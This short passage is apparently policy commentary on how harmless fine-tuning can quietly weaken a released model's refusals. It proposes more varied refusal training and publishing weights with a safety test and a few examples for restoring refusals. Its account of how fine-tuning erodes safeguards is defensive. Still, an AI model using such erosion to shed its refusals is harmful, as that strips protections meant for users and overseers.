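Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and a business may not notice. This gives developers a better reason to change what they publish. They could train refusals on more varied answers, so that fine-tuning weakens them more slowly, and publish the weights with a short safety test and a few examples for restoring refusals. Businesses could then check for the damage and often undo it themselves, since a small number of safety examples has restored refusals in several models.
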